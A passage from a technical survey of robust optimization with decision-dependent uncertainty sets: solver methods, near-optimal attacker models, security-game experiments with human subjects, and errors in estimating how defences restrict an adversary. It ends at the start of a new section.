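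With 40 attacks, there are about a trillion combinations to check for each defense. But if the attack times are small whole numbers, dynamic programming can check a defense quickly by building a table of the totals the attacker can reach. A modeler can therefore make the problem easier by rounding attack times down to whole hours, which keeps the guarantee valid.

### General-purpose solvers

A decision-dependent robust problem can be written as a bilevel program and given to a bilevel solver. The open-source solver MibS accepts followers with whole-number choices. Solvers of this kind first let the leader choose the follower's reply as well. They then check whether the follower has a better reply and, if so, exclude the current solution and continue.

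The modeler first has to remove products of the two players' decisions. In the shortest-path problem, for instance, a road causes a delay only if the driver uses it and the adversary attacks it. Three linear inequalities can replace each product, and Lefebvre and colleagues prove in their computational study that these inequalities are needed only in the adversary's problem. Even so, for a network with 20 nodes and 304 roads, the adversary's problem has 1,217 constraints, 912 of them from the products.

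Yasol, another solver, handles quantified integer programs, in which "there exists" or "for every" applies to each variable. The robust problem fits this form directly, because the goal is to find an $x$ such that the constraints hold for every $u$ in $U(x)$. The study tests two versions that treat the products differently. One puts the inequalities into the uncertainty set, and the other adds a third move, after both players have chosen, that sets the values of the products.

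The table shows how many of 100 instances each method solved within two hours when the adversary had a discrete budgeted set.

| Task | MibS | Yasol, products in the set | Yasol, third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 95 | 32 | 29 |
| Packing | 36 | 17 | 25 |

The shortest-path networks had at most 20 nodes, and Yasol solved none with more than 8. In the packing test, MibS solved instances with up to 50 items. With discrete knapsack sets, MibS solved almost all the shortest-path instances, while Yasol solved 82 with the third move and 27 without it. MibS solved packing instances with up to 120 items, and Yasol solved them with up to 90.

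The budgeted results compare the solvers fairly, but they make the problem look harder than it is. The set in that test limits only the number of attacks, and protection is complete. Allowing fractional attacks therefore makes no difference once the budget is rounded down to a whole number, so dualization gives the exact answer. When all attacks count equally toward the budget, dualization is worth trying before a bilevel solver.

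### Branch-and-cut

The March 2026 paper by Lefebvre and colleagues introduces a method that keeps the adversary's variables out of the main problem. The main problem contains only the defender's decisions and a variable $\eta$ for the worst-case damage, and the solver learns about attacks as it goes. It splits the possible decisions into branches and repeats these steps in each one:

1. Solve the main problem with the attacks found so far, ignoring the requirement that decisions be whole numbers.
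2. Discard the branch if it has no solution or cannot beat the best defense already found.
3. If a decision has a fractional value, split the branch or add a constraint that excludes the fraction.
4. Otherwise, compute the true worst attack on this defense. If the defense still satisfies all the constraints, record it as the best so far. If not, add a constraint based on the attack, called a cut, and return to step 1.

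The best cuts come from a simple observation about blocking. Take any attack plan $\hat u$ that the attacker could carry out if the defender blocked nothing. After the defender chooses $x$, the attacker can still carry out the unblocked part of the plan, because dropping some attacks never uses more time. The damage is therefore at least

$$\eta \ge \sum_i b_i \hat u_i (1 - x_i).$$

This inequality, called the interdiction cut, holds for every $x$, so the solver can use it in all branches. Together, the cuts for all plans give the exact worst case, because the worst attack on any defense is one of the plans and contains no blocked attacks. If the damage also depends on what the defender exposes, as when a driver chooses a route, we multiply each term by that exposure and again use linear inequalities to represent the resulting products.

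The table follows the four-attack example, leaving out the branching. In each round, solving the main problem gives the defense that works best against the plans found so far.

| Round | Attacks blocked | Damage according to the cuts | True worst damage | Worst attack plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 11 | 4 and 7 |
| 2 | 4 and 7 | 0 | 11 | 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 6 and 7 | 5 | 9 | 4 and 5 |
| 4 | 5 and 7 | 6 | 10 | 4 and 6 |
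| 5 | 4 and 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The estimate from the cuts never exceeds the damage under the best defense, so when it equals the true damage in round 5, that round's defense is optimal.

Interdiction cuts are invalid if the defender can also reduce the attacker's total time. The cut from the plan "4 and 7" assumes that the attacker has 11 hours. If a measure reduces this to 10, the attacker can no longer carry out the plan, and the cut overstates the damage. In this case, Lefebvre and colleagues use intersection cuts, which rely on the weaker fact that the damage is at least what a plan does wherever that plan remains possible. These cuts are valid only within the current branch.

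They tested the method on packing problems with 20 to 100 items, where the adversary increases the weight of some items under 1 to 1,000 shared limits. In one test the defender could protect items completely, and in the other the defender's choices changed the limits. The table shows how many of 100 instances each method solved in two hours.

| Method | Items can be protected | Choices change the limits |
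|---|---|---|
| Branching with interdiction cuts | 97 | Not applicable |
| Branching with intersection cuts | 52 | 58 |
| Branching without either kind of cut | 42 | 62 |
| Bilevel version with intersection cuts | 45 | 26 |
| MibS | 43 | 45 |
| Yasol | 41 | 41 |

Interdiction cuts helped a lot, but intersection cuts helped much less and slightly hurt performance in the second test. In that test, the gain over the bilevel version seems to come mainly from the smaller main problem. A further test on 223 problems from a library of bilevel programs is consistent with this. The new method solved 129 problems with intersection cuts and 127 without them, while the bilevel version solved 119 with them and 84 without.

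More limits on the adversary generally made the problems easier. Using interdiction cuts, the solver finished 22 of the 25 instances that had a single limit and all 75 that had ten or more. A modeler who knows of several real constraints on an attacker, such as money and time, therefore has no computational reason to leave any out.

### Generating constraints and drawing attacks as paths

Lozano and Borrero (2025), in *On solving integer robust optimization problems with integer decision-dependent uncertainty sets*, handle changing limits differently. Their first method also collects attacks one at a time, but it adds yes-or-no variables to model how the adversary's options depend on the decision, so the constraint for an attack applies only when that attack is possible. For example, if a measure reduces the attacker's time to 10 hours, the constraint for "4 and 7" no longer applies. This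 method solved small and medium instances within a few minutes.

Their other method uses decision diagrams, which are networks where each path from start to finish represents one possible attack plan. For the four attacks above, the network would cover them in order and record the hours used so far. Each step that adds an attack would have a length equal to that attack's damage, so the longest path would be the worst plan. Finding the longest path in a network without loops is a linear program, so dualization is possible again. However, the network can become very large if the attacker's effort can add up to many different totals.

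The second method gives each uncertain constraint its own adversary and its own path. It outperformed the first when there was only one such constraint. Lozano and Borrero also used the first method to plan road maintenance when roads may fail. It took a few minutes to solve the problem on networks with hundreds of nodes and on the order of a thousand roads. The MibS test used 20-node networks, but for a different problem, so the sizes are not directly comparable.

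### When the defender can respond

In the defender-attacker-defender model of a power grid, the operator first hardens some lines and later reroutes power around the damage. Zeng and Wang (2022), in *Two-Stage Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Uncertainty*, study the general form of this problem:

$$\min_{x \in X} \; c_1^\top x + \max_{u \in U(x)} \; \min_{y \in Y(x,u)} \; c_2^\top y.$$

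Here $y$ is the defender's lowest-cost feasible response to the attack. This problem is NP-hard even if the uncertainty set is fixed and all choices are continuous.

For fixed sets, the standard method is column-and-constraint generation, which *Deep Learning for Two-Stage Robust Integer Optimization* (2023) describes step by step. A main problem finds the best $x$ against a short list of attacks, with a separate response to each. The problem's optimal value is a lower bound on the true cost because the problem leaves out all other attacks. A second problem finds the worst attack on this $x$, which gives an upper bound. The method adds that attack to the list and repeats until the two bounds meet.

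With a decision-dependent set, an attack found for one $x$ may be impossible for another, so the lower bound can be wrong. In the traffic example from the previous section, a company runs a share $x$ of its traffic on a new system, and an attack can affect at most the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$. Each unit on the old system costs 0.2. Suppose that after an attack, the company replaces the affected traffic at a price of 1 per unit, and that it could instead outsource everything from the start for 0.25, without risk.

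If the method starts with $x = 0.3$, the worst attack is $u = 0.3$. Once this attack is on the list, the main problem applies it to every $x$, so running the systems in-house appears to cost at least 0.3. The method therefore chooses outsourcing, and it stops because both bounds are now 0.25. But moving everything to the new system would have cost nothing, because no attack is possible at $x = 1$.

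Zeng and Wang's solution, parametric column-and-constraint generation, stores the reason why an attack was harmful instead of the attack itself. Suppose the response must satisfy $By \ge d - Ax - Eu$ with $y \ge 0$. The dual of the response problem assigns a price $\pi$ to each of these requirements. The set of possible prices depends on neither $x$ nor $u$, so prices found for one decision remain usable for all others. For each stored $\pi$, the main problem includes an attack that is the worst possible at those prices for whichever $x$ it is considering:

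$$u \in \arg\max_{v \in U(x)} \; (-Ev)^\top \pi.$$

In the example, the stored price is 1 per unit of affected traffic. At that price, the worst attack is always the largest possible, so the main problem uses $u = \min\{x, 1-x\}$ instead of 0.3. It then finds $x = 1$ at a cost of 0, and the bounds meet at the right answer.

The method always finishes because only finitely many corners of the set of prices matter. If a decision leaves the defender with no workable response to some attack, the method similarly excludes it. Zeng and Wang show that the theoretical limits on the number of rounds are comparable to those for fixed sets. However, each round takes more computation because the main problem must contain the optimality conditions for every stored attack.

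Those conditions exist only for continuous choices. For sets that also contain yes-or-no attacks, Wang and Zeng store the discrete part of the attack together with the dual values and let the continuous part adapt to $x$. If a new decision makes the discrete part impossible, its constraints no longer apply. If the defender has finitely many options, the method takes at most as many rounds as there are options, and in practice it needed far fewer rounds.

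Wang and Zeng test their method on the problem of where to build facilities for customers at 40 sites, when building a facility creates additional demand nearby. Two consultants disagree about how much. Wang and Zeng assume that one consultant is right about each customer, and they limit how many customers the consultant with the higher estimates can be right about. Using one wide range that covers both estimates would be more cautious, but it made the guaranteed cost up to 12% higher. With the discrete choice between consultants, the method took three to five rounds and about one to four and a half minutes.

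If the defender's response includes yes-or-no choices, such as whether to shut down a system, finding the worst attack requires its own inner loop. Wang and Zeng also propose a faster approximation that gives upper and lower bounds on the optimal cost, so a modeler can see how far from optimal the result might be.

### Sets that allow the simpler method

Zeng and Wang show that if protection is complete and the adversary can always drop part of an attack, the modeler can keep protected targets in a fixed set, treat attacks on them as having no effect, and use the ordinary method. This covers the standard hardening problem for power grids, although Ma, Cao and colleagues model the changing set directly in *Proactive Robust Hardening of Resilient Power Distribution Network* (2025). It does not cover partial protection, as in the road network.

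The ordinary method also works if decisions only set lower and upper limits for each unknown, as in the model of the British grid, because it can store each unknown's position between its limits instead of its value. Power engineers have also developed variants of column-and-constraint generation for sets that change. *Robust Generation Dispatch with Strategic Renewable Power Curtailment and Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2022) uses one to decide how much renewable power to curtail in advance, and proves that the variant reaches the optimum in finitely many rounds. *Robust Distribution Network Reconfiguration Using Mapping-based Column-and-Constraint Generation* (2025) models a network operator who sets upper limits on renewable generators' output.

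Zeng and Wang also found that making a fixed set depend on the decision can speed up the calculation. If a modeler can prove that only certain attacks could be the worst for a given $x$, removing the others from the set can greatly reduce the number of rounds without changing the answer. For example, if attacking an unused road never helps the adversary, the set can leave out attacks on unused roads.

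### Several rounds of attack and response

If attacks and responses alternate several times, the defender needs a plan for every possible history, and finding the best plan is usually intractable. Decision rules make the problem easier by restricting later responses to a family of simple functions. With a linear rule, the response to an observed attack $u$ is $y(u) = y_0 + Yu$, and the defender chooses $y_0$ and $Y$ at the start. The problem then has only one round of decisions, so dualization can apply. The resulting plan works against every attack in the set, but a more flexible plan might perform better.

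Feng, Feng and Zhang (2020), in *Multistage Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Under Endogenous Uncertainty*, use more flexible rules. They divide the range of each unknown at chosen breakpoints. With one breakpoint at 0.5, a response could take the form

$$y(u) = y_0 + y_1 \min\{u, 0.5\} + y_2 \max\{u - 0.5,\, 0\} + y_3 \, \mathbb{1}[u \ge 0.5],$$

where the last term equals $y_3$ once $u$ reaches 0.5 and zero before that. A defender could thus respond slowly to small attacks, faster to large ones, and make a jump at the breakpoint. A rule made only of such jumps can represent yes-or-no responses, such as shutting down a system when an attack reaches a certain level.

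In the model, yes-or-no decisions in every round can change the uncertainty set for later rounds, and the resulting problem is a mixed-integer linear program that standard solvers can handle. Letting continuous decisions change the set too would bring back the products of variables. Adding breakpoints makes the rules more flexible but the program larger. The method replaces the divided uncertainty set with a slightly larger one that is easier to describe, which makes the plan more cautious.

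Zhang and Feng, in *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty*, add decisions about what to observe. For instance, building a pilot plant narrows the range of capacities a company has to plan for in the full-size plant it is considering, but doesn't change the capacity itself. In the model, a response can depend on an unknown only if the company has paid to observe it. Zhang and Feng apply the framework to problems such as maintenance with inspections and production scheduling.

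Monitoring helps a defender in the same way, by letting later responses depend on what the attacker has done. It does not remove any of the attacker's options, so it should not shrink the set of attacks that $U(x)$ allows at the start. Treating better monitoring as a limit on the attacker would overstate the protection it gives before anyone detects an attack.

The table gives a starting point for choosing a method. The sizes come from the tests described in this section and the previous one, so they are rough guides.

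| Adversary's choices | Defender's response | Method | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | None | Dualization | Thousands of items; up to about 30,000 roads |
| Fixed number of equal attacks, complete protection | None | Dualization, allowing fractions | Similar to the continuous case |
| Attacks of unequal effort, complete protection | None | Branch-and-cut with interdiction cuts | About 100 items |
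| Discrete, with limits that change | None | Branching with the adversary kept out of the main problem, or constraint generation | Dozens of items, with many failures at two hours |
| Continuous or mixed | One, continuous | Parametric column-and-constraint generation | About 40 sites, in minutes |
| Continuous | Several, some yes-or-no | Decision rules | Depends on the number of rounds and breakpoints; approximate |

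## Allowing for an adversary who does not respond optimally

A Stackelberg model assumes that the attacker picks its best option, while a worst-case model assumes nothing about the attacker's choice. Real attackers usually fall between the two, because they pursue their aims sensibly but miscalculate, run out of time, or value things a little differently from what the defender assumed. A decision-dependent uncertainty set can represent such an attacker if it contains every option that is nearly as good for the attacker as the best one.

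### The near-optimal response set

Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2019), in *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization*, let the follower fall short of its best payoff by up to a tolerance $\delta$. With $f$ for the follower's payoff and $\chi(x)$ for the highest payoff available under decision $x$, the near-optimal response set is

$$Z(x;\delta) = \{ u \in U(x) : f(x,u) \ge \chi(x) - \delta \},$$

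and the leader solves

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{u \in Z(x;\delta)} \; F(x,u).$$

When the tolerance $\delta$ is 0, the near-optimal set contains only the follower's best replies, which gives the pessimistic Stackelberg model. Once $\delta$ exceeds the difference in value between the follower's best and worst options, the set is all of $U(x)$, and the model is ordinary worst-case optimization. The near-optimal set can change with $x$ even if $U$ is fixed, because the leader's decision changes what each option is worth to the follower.

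In the earlier example, a leader buys protection $x$ at a price of 1 per unit and loses 2 per unit of harm, while the follower wants harm to be as close as possible to 0.2. Without protection, a follower with tolerance $\delta$ may do harm of up to $0.2 + \delta$, so the leader's cost is $0.4 + 2\delta$. Full protection always costs 1. The leader should therefore buy nothing while $\delta$ is below 0.3 and full protection above that. In this example, the leader's decision switches only once as $\delta$ rises, from the Stackelberg decision to the worst-case one.

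### When the middle model disagrees with both extremes

The path between the extremes is not always so direct. Suppose a defender chooses defense A or B, and an attacker chooses attack a, b or c. Each pair of numbers below gives the attacker's payoff followed by the defender's loss.

| Defense | Attack a | Attack b | Attack c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 3) | (4, 9) | (0, 10) |
| B | (5, 5) | (2, 6) | (1, 12) |

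The attacker's best option is always a, so a Stackelberg defender picks A and expects to lose 3. A worst-case defender also picks A, because A limits the loss to 10 instead of 12. But under defense A, attack b is only one point worse for the attacker than a, and the defender loses three times as much from it.

| Tolerance $\delta$ | Worst loss with A | Worst loss with B | Better defense |
|---|---|---|---|
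| 0 to just below 1 | 3 | 5 | A |
| 1 to just below 3 | 9 | 5 | B |
| 3 to just below 4 | 9 | 6 | B |
| 4 to just below 5 | 9 | 12 | A |
| 5 or more | 10 | 12 | A |

The defender's guaranteed loss never falls as $\delta$ grows, so it always lies between the values from the two extreme models. The recommended defense, however, can differ from the one that both extremes recommend, as it does here for every $\delta$ from 1 to just below 4. Agreement between the extremes therefore doesn't show that the attacker's precision is irrelevant. Anyone who recommends B has to justify the choice of $\delta$, because neither extreme model supports B.

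### Reformulation and computing cost

Besançon and colleagues offer two versions of the model. One protects only the leader's constraints against near-optimal replies, and calculates the leader's cost by assuming the follower chooses, among its optimal replies, the one that is best for the leader. The other also protects the cost, as in the formula above. A defender mainly concerned with harm should use the second version, or write the harm as a constraint.

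One of their examples shows what a protected constraint does. A leader wants to keep $x$ small but needs at least $1 - x/10$ units from a follower, who can deliver up to $1 + x/10$ and wants to deliver as much as possible. If the follower always delivers the maximum, $x = 0$ is enough, but it leaves no margin. If the follower may fall short by 0.1, the leader must raise $x$ to 0.5. The follower can then deliver 1.05 but may deliver only 0.95, which is exactly what the leader needs.

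When the follower's problem is linear, dualization applies again. Suppose the follower maximizes $g^\top u$ subject to $Du \le d + \Delta x$, each unit of $u_i$ does $a_i$ of harm, and $v$ is a best reply. The most harm that any near-optimal reply can do is

$$\min_{\lambda,\,\mu \ge 0} \; (d + \Delta x)^\top \lambda + \mu\,(\delta - g^\top v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D^\top \lambda - \mu g = a.$$

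The new multiplier $\mu$ on the near-optimality condition measures how much additional harm each extra unit of tolerance allows, so it helps show how much the choice of $\delta$ matters. In the protection example, $\mu$ equals 1 when the leader buys nothing. Each unit of harm adds 2 to the leader's cost, so each extra unit of tolerance also adds 2.

The objective contains products of the multipliers with both $x$ and $v$. The set of valid multipliers does not depend on $x$ or $v$, so Besançon and colleagues can list its corners in advance, as Chen and colleagues do for continuous decisions. They then require that at least one corner give a bound below the leader's limit. As in any bilevel program, the model also needs conditions that make $v$ a best reply. The result is a mixed-integer linear program.

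In tests on a laptop, a version that kept the products solved only the smallest problems, with five variables and five constraints per player. The corner version typically solved those in under a tenth of a second. With ten of each, its median solution time was 14 seconds, but its mean was 207 seconds. On problems adapted from a public library, with 14 constraints on the follower, its median was almost six minutes. Memory also limits the corner version, because the program has to store every corner.

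The same tests show how fragile ordinary bilevel solutions can be. Besançon and colleagues solved 100 of the library problems under the optimistic convention and then let the follower fall about 1% short of its best value. In 57 of the 100, some near-optimal reply violated one of the leader's constraints. These are artificial problems, so the proportion is weak evidence about any real defense. Among 1,000 small random problems, the number with no solution rose from 366 at $\delta = 0.01$ to 595 at $\delta = 1$. Where a solution remained, the leader's objective value hardly worsened. However, these tests protected only the constraints, so they probably understate how much the objective value would worsen if it were protected too.

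### Robust Stackelberg equilibria

Many security problems let the defender randomize, for example by varying which doors the guards watch. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies near-optimal replies in this setting. The leader commits to probabilities over $m$ actions. The follower sees the probabilities, but not which action the leader will draw, and picks one of $n$ replies. The leader plans for the reply that is worst for the leader among those that give the follower a payoff within $\delta$ of the best available.

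Gan and colleagues count a reply as near-optimal only if its shortfall is strictly less than $\delta$. This detail determines whether a best strategy exists. Suppose the leader's favorite action leaves a harmful reply exactly $\delta$ short of the follower's best. If that reply counted as near-optimal, the leader could exclude it by mixing in another action with a tiny probability. A smaller probability would always be better, but zero would not exclude the reply, so the leader would have no best choice. They prove that with the strict inequality, a best strategy exists in every game for every $\delta > 0$.

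Randomizing can also reduce the jumps in the A/B example. At $\delta = 2$, defense B alone limits the loss to 5. If the defender uses A and B each half the time, attack a is worth 5 to the attacker on average and attack b is worth 3. The gap of 2 is just enough to exclude attack b, and the expected loss from attack a is 4. This works only if the attacker must choose before learning which defense is in place.

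Gan and colleagues turn this idea into a general guarantee. With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they define the inducibility gap $\kappa$ as the largest margin such that, for every reply, the leader has some strategy that makes that reply better for the follower than any other by at least $\kappa$. If $0 < \delta < \kappa$, the leader's guaranteed payoff is at most $\delta/\kappa$ below the optimistic Stackelberg payoff.

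The proof mixes two strategies. The leader plays the optimistic strategy with probability $1 - \delta/\kappa$, and with probability $\delta/\kappa$ plays the strategy that makes the desired reply better by $\kappa$. The desired reply is then better than every other by at least $\delta$, so it is the only one in the near-optimal set. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the leader gives up at most 0.1. The leader's payoff also changes continuously with $\delta$ in this range, but it can jump once $\delta$ reaches $\kappa$. (The guarantee doesn't cover the A/B example, because no mixture of defenses makes b or c the attacker's favorite.)

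They also construct a game where the optimistic strategy and the worst-case strategy both do at least 0.25 worse than the robust one when the follower replies near-optimally. This is a large gap on a scale from 0 to 1, and it confirms that solving the two extreme models cannot replace solving the middle one.

The robust solution is harder to compute than the optimistic one, which standard methods find quickly. Gan and colleagues prove that even getting within $1/(2n)$ of the best robust payoff is NP-hard. Their exact method solves a linear program for every combination of a possible near-optimal set, the member that is best for the follower, and the member that is worst for the leader. With eight replies there are at most 4,608 combinations, which is manageable, but each additional reply more than doubles that number. They also give an approximation method whose running time grows more slowly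 than exponentially, though faster than any polynomial. A defender who picks one defense from a short list avoids this difficulty, because finding the worst near-optimal attack on each defense only requires comparing payoffs.

*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) considers a leader with several followers, who respond with an equilibrium among themselves. The leader prepares for the equilibrium that is worst for the leader. The set of equilibria can be very sensitive to the leader's decision, which is a problem in practice because leaders often carry out the best decision only approximately.

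### Experiments with human attackers

Security games provide most of the evidence on how far people stray from their best option. Since 2007, Los Angeles International Airport had scheduled security patrols using a Stackelberg model that assumed perfectly rational attackers. Pita, Jain and colleagues tested an alternative called COBRA in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (2010). COBRA uses a near-optimal set and assumes anchoring, meaning that attackers who have seen little of the defense partly believe every option is equally well guarded.

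In the experiment, each subject tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors, three of which had guards. Before choosing, the subjects saw the rewards and penalties for every door, and they either saw the guards' positions 0, 5 or 20 times or learned their exact probabilities. Including follow-up tests, 218 people played 2,960 games. Most were engineering students, who earned or lost 15 cents per point. Rewards ran from 1 to 10 points and penalties from −10 to −1, and Pita and colleagues set $\delta$ to 2.5.

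The table covers the first of four payoff structures, with 40 subjects who knew the exact probabilities. For each model, it gives the average result the defender expected and the share of subjects whose choice gave the defender at least that much.

| Model | Expected result for the defender | Choices that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply, ties in the defender's favor | 0.39 | 12.5% |
| Near-optimal set, $\delta = 2.5$ | −0.36 | 70% |
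| Worst case | −1.63 | 100% |

The Stackelberg prediction held for only 5 of the 40 subjects. The near-optimal set included the doors chosen by 28 subjects, but the other 12 chose doors outside it. Such choices can lead to large losses, because this schedule left two doors where the defender would lose an average of 3.69 and 4.58 if attacked.

Under the same conditions, one version of COBRA lost an average of 0.33 points per game, and the Stackelberg schedule lost 2.19. This version also assumed anchoring, so the improvement does not come from $\delta$ alone. With the near-optimal set alone, the defender did better than with the Stackelberg schedule in two of the four payoff structures when subjects had plenty of information. In the third, the Stackelberg schedule did significantly better against fully informed subjects than every alternative tested at first. One anchoring setting later scored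 −1.35 against the Stackelberg schedule's −1.5, but Pita and colleagues tried it while looking for a better setting. The fourth was a zero-sum game, where the two schedules are identical because the attacker's mistakes can only help the defender.

The cutoff itself is a weakness. An attack just inside the near-optimal set counts fully, while an attack just outside it doesn't count at all, however harmful it is. In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaced the cutoff with a sliding limit in an algorithm called MATCH. The defender's extra loss from a deviation may be at most $\beta$ times what the attacker gives up by deviating. In the notation used here, the defender solves

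$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{u \in U(x)} \; \Big\{ F(x,u) - \beta\big(\chi(x) - f(x,u)\big) \Big\}.$$

Every attack now counts, but an attack is discounted more the more the attacker loses by choosing it. With $\beta = 0$ this is the worst-case model, and with a very large $\beta$ it is close to the Stackelberg model. In the A/B example, B is the better defense for every $\beta$ between 1 and 4, and A is better outside that range. So even without a sharp cutoff, an intermediate model can give a different best defense from both extremes.

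The main rival approach is to predict how people choose instead of guarding against a range of possible choices. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, built defender strategies on two such models. One was prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses differently from gains. The other was quantal response, in which people choose option $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{\rho f(x,u)}$, so they choose better options more often and rarely choose much worse ones. A larger $\rho$ makes the best option more likely.

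Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with a defense based on quantal response, using 363 online workers, 104 payoff structures and 8,823 games. They fixed $\beta$ at 1 without tuning it. In 100 newly generated structures, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and quantal response in 6, and the other 52 showed no significant difference. When they refitted $\rho$ separately for 15 of the structures that MATCH had won, MATCH still did significantly better in 8 and worse in none. The fitted values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so an estimate from one game was a poor guide to the value in another.

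The lead didn't last. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the random choice of quantal response but replaced the expected payoff with a weighted sum that people might actually use:

$$-9.85 \times \text{probability of a guard} + 0.37 \times \text{reward} + 0.15 \times \text{penalty}.$$

They estimated the weights from 33 people playing 10 games. The new model's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 51 of 100 other payoff structures, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response. They then compared a defense based on the new model with MATCH in 22 payoff structures per condition. The table counts statistically significant differences.

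| Attackers and game | Fitted model better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Same, with MATCH using the weighted sum and a tuned $\beta$ | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The fitted model's advantage over MATCH is clearest when its data come from the same kind of people playing the same kind of game. The advantage shrinks against experts from Israeli military intelligence or in a larger game, and grows again once the weights are re-estimated. Giving MATCH the same information narrows the gap considerably. A defender with good data on attackers' choices should probably use them, whichever model they go into. The case for the robust approach is stronger when such data are unavailable.

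Both studies compare average results, which the fitted model is used to maximize. A robust defense is meant to limit bad outcomes, which an average can hide. The players also chose from a short list of options with every payoff shown on the screen. The experiments therefore test how precisely people pursue known aims, but a real defender may also be wrong about the adversary's aims or options.

### Choosing the tolerance

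Nobody can observe $\delta$, which is measured in the arbitrary units of the attacker's payoff. Multiplying all of an attacker's payoffs by ten leaves the best replies unchanged, but the modeler must also multiply $\delta$ by ten to keep the same near-optimal replies. A near-optimal model therefore requires knowing how much the attacker prefers one option to another, while a Stackelberg model with a fixed list of attacks requires only the order. Even Pita and colleagues, who designed the payoffs themselves, did not measure $\delta$ for COBRA. They chose 2.5 because it put three or four of the eight doors in the set, roughly halfway between the extreme models.

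The defender can derive $\delta$ from its uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs. Suppose each payoff estimate is off by at most $\eta$. The estimate for the attacker's true best option may be up to $\eta$ too low, and the estimate for the option that looks best may be up to $\eta$ too high. The estimated payoff of the true best option is therefore within $2\eta$ of the highest estimate, so $\delta = 2\eta$ is always enough for an attacker who optimizes perfectly. In the A/B example, an error of half a point is enough to make B the better defense.

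Gan and colleagues count it as an advantage that the set does not depend on why the attacker deviates. The same $\delta$ can cover wrong payoffs, an attacker who misreads the defense, or one who fails to find the best option. Beck and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the data from "decision uncertainty", in which a leader is unsure of the follower's reaction or a follower is unsure of the leader's decision.

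Other models specify why the adversary does not respond optimally. In *A Robust Approach for Modeling Limited Observability in Bilevel Optimization*, Beck and Schmidt consider a follower who cannot observe the leader's decision precisely and protects itself against that uncertainty. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* shares a name with the work of Gan and colleagues but addresses uncertainty about the opponent's payoffs in games with many moves. Modeling a specific cause can be less conservative than allowing a general tolerance, if the modeler has identified the right cause.

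A modeler could also use data on past choices, calculating how far each one fell short of the best option and setting $\delta$ to cover, say, 90% of these shortfalls. But people may deviate more under some defenses than under others. Pita and colleagues found that the most evenly spread guard schedules were not the best in three of their four payoff structures, even against fully informed subjects, and suggested that people may have trouble evaluating complicated strategies. If so, $\delta$ depends on the decision, and an estimate from an old defense may be too small for a new one.

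The modeler can also ask how much imprecision each defense can withstand. Besançon and colleagues define a radius of near-optimal feasibility, the largest $\delta$ for which the leader can still satisfy every constraint. If the defender in the A/B example can accept a loss of at most 5, A is safe for $\delta$ below 1 and B for $\delta$ below 3. If the limit is 9, these thresholds rise to 5 for A and 4 for B. The defender then needs to judge only whether attackers are likely to be less precise than a defense's threshold allows.

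A defender who does not know $\delta$ can still compare how much the wrong choice would add to the guaranteed loss. Choosing A adds up to 4 points when $\delta$ is between 1 and 3, while choosing B adds up to 3 points when $\delta$ is between 4 and 5. This slightly favors B, but only if the defender considers all these values of $\delta$ plausible. If attackers almost never give up a full point, A is the better choice.

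## Estimating how the adversary's options depend on the decision

Every decision-dependent set contains estimates of how much each decision changes the adversary's options, such as the estimate that protecting a road lowers its cap by 80%. If those estimates are wrong, the model can lead to worse decisions than a fixed set would.

Suppose an attacker can do one unit of harm, which costs the defender 10. Protection costs 4, and the modeler believes it reduces the possible harm by 80%. The predicted worst-case total is $4 + 10 \times 0.2 = 6$ with protection and 10 without it, so the defender buys protection. If the true reduction is only 20%, the total with protection is $4 + 8 = 12$, and the defender would have done better to buy nothing. For a true reduction of $r$, the total with protection is $14 - 10r$, which is below 10 only if $r$ is above 40%.

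A defender who makes the opposite mistake, assuming 20% when the truth is 80%, buys nothing and loses 10 instead of 6. The extra loss of 4 is twice that of the first mistake, but the predicted worst case of 10 still holds. The defender who overestimated protection expected to lose at most 6 and may lose 12. Overestimates are therefore the more serious error for anyone who uses the prediction to decide whether a system is safe enough to run.

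### How optimization selects for errors

Optimization favors decisions that make the modeled set of adversary options small, so it is more likely to choose a decision when the model overestimates how much that decision restricts the adversary.

Suppose the defender can buy one of ten measures. Each costs 4 and actually reduces the harm by 30%, less than the 40% needed to break even, so none is worth buying. The estimates of these reductions have independent errors, uniformly distributed between −20 and +20 percentage points. Any one estimate has a 25% chance of exceeding the break-even point, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 94%. The solver recommends the measure with the highest estimate, which averages about 46%. The model then predicts a total of about 9.4, but the true total is 11. This bias, known as the optimizer's curse, comes from picking the measure that looks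 best, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

The road network leaves little room for such errors. Among the three routes in the example, A–E–C–B with C–B protected is the best plan only if protection lowers the cap by more than about 75%, and Nohadani and Sharma assume 80%. With a true reduction of 20%, the worst case on that route is 122.5 units instead of 108.1. A driver who ignored protection and took the long way round would travel at most 110.15. (The break-even point and the 122.5 follow from the road lengths in the paper.)

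In pricing tests, Rahimian and Mehrotra varied how strongly prices affected the mean and the variance of demand. Modeling the dependence helped more as the effect on the mean grew, but its benefit hardly changed with the effect on the variance. This suggests that a defender who cares about average losses would probably do best to start by estimating the average effect of each defensive measure. However, the test data followed the same formulas as the model, so the tests show how much ignoring a dependence hurts decisions, not how much estimating it wrongly does.

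### Evidence from past decisions and trials

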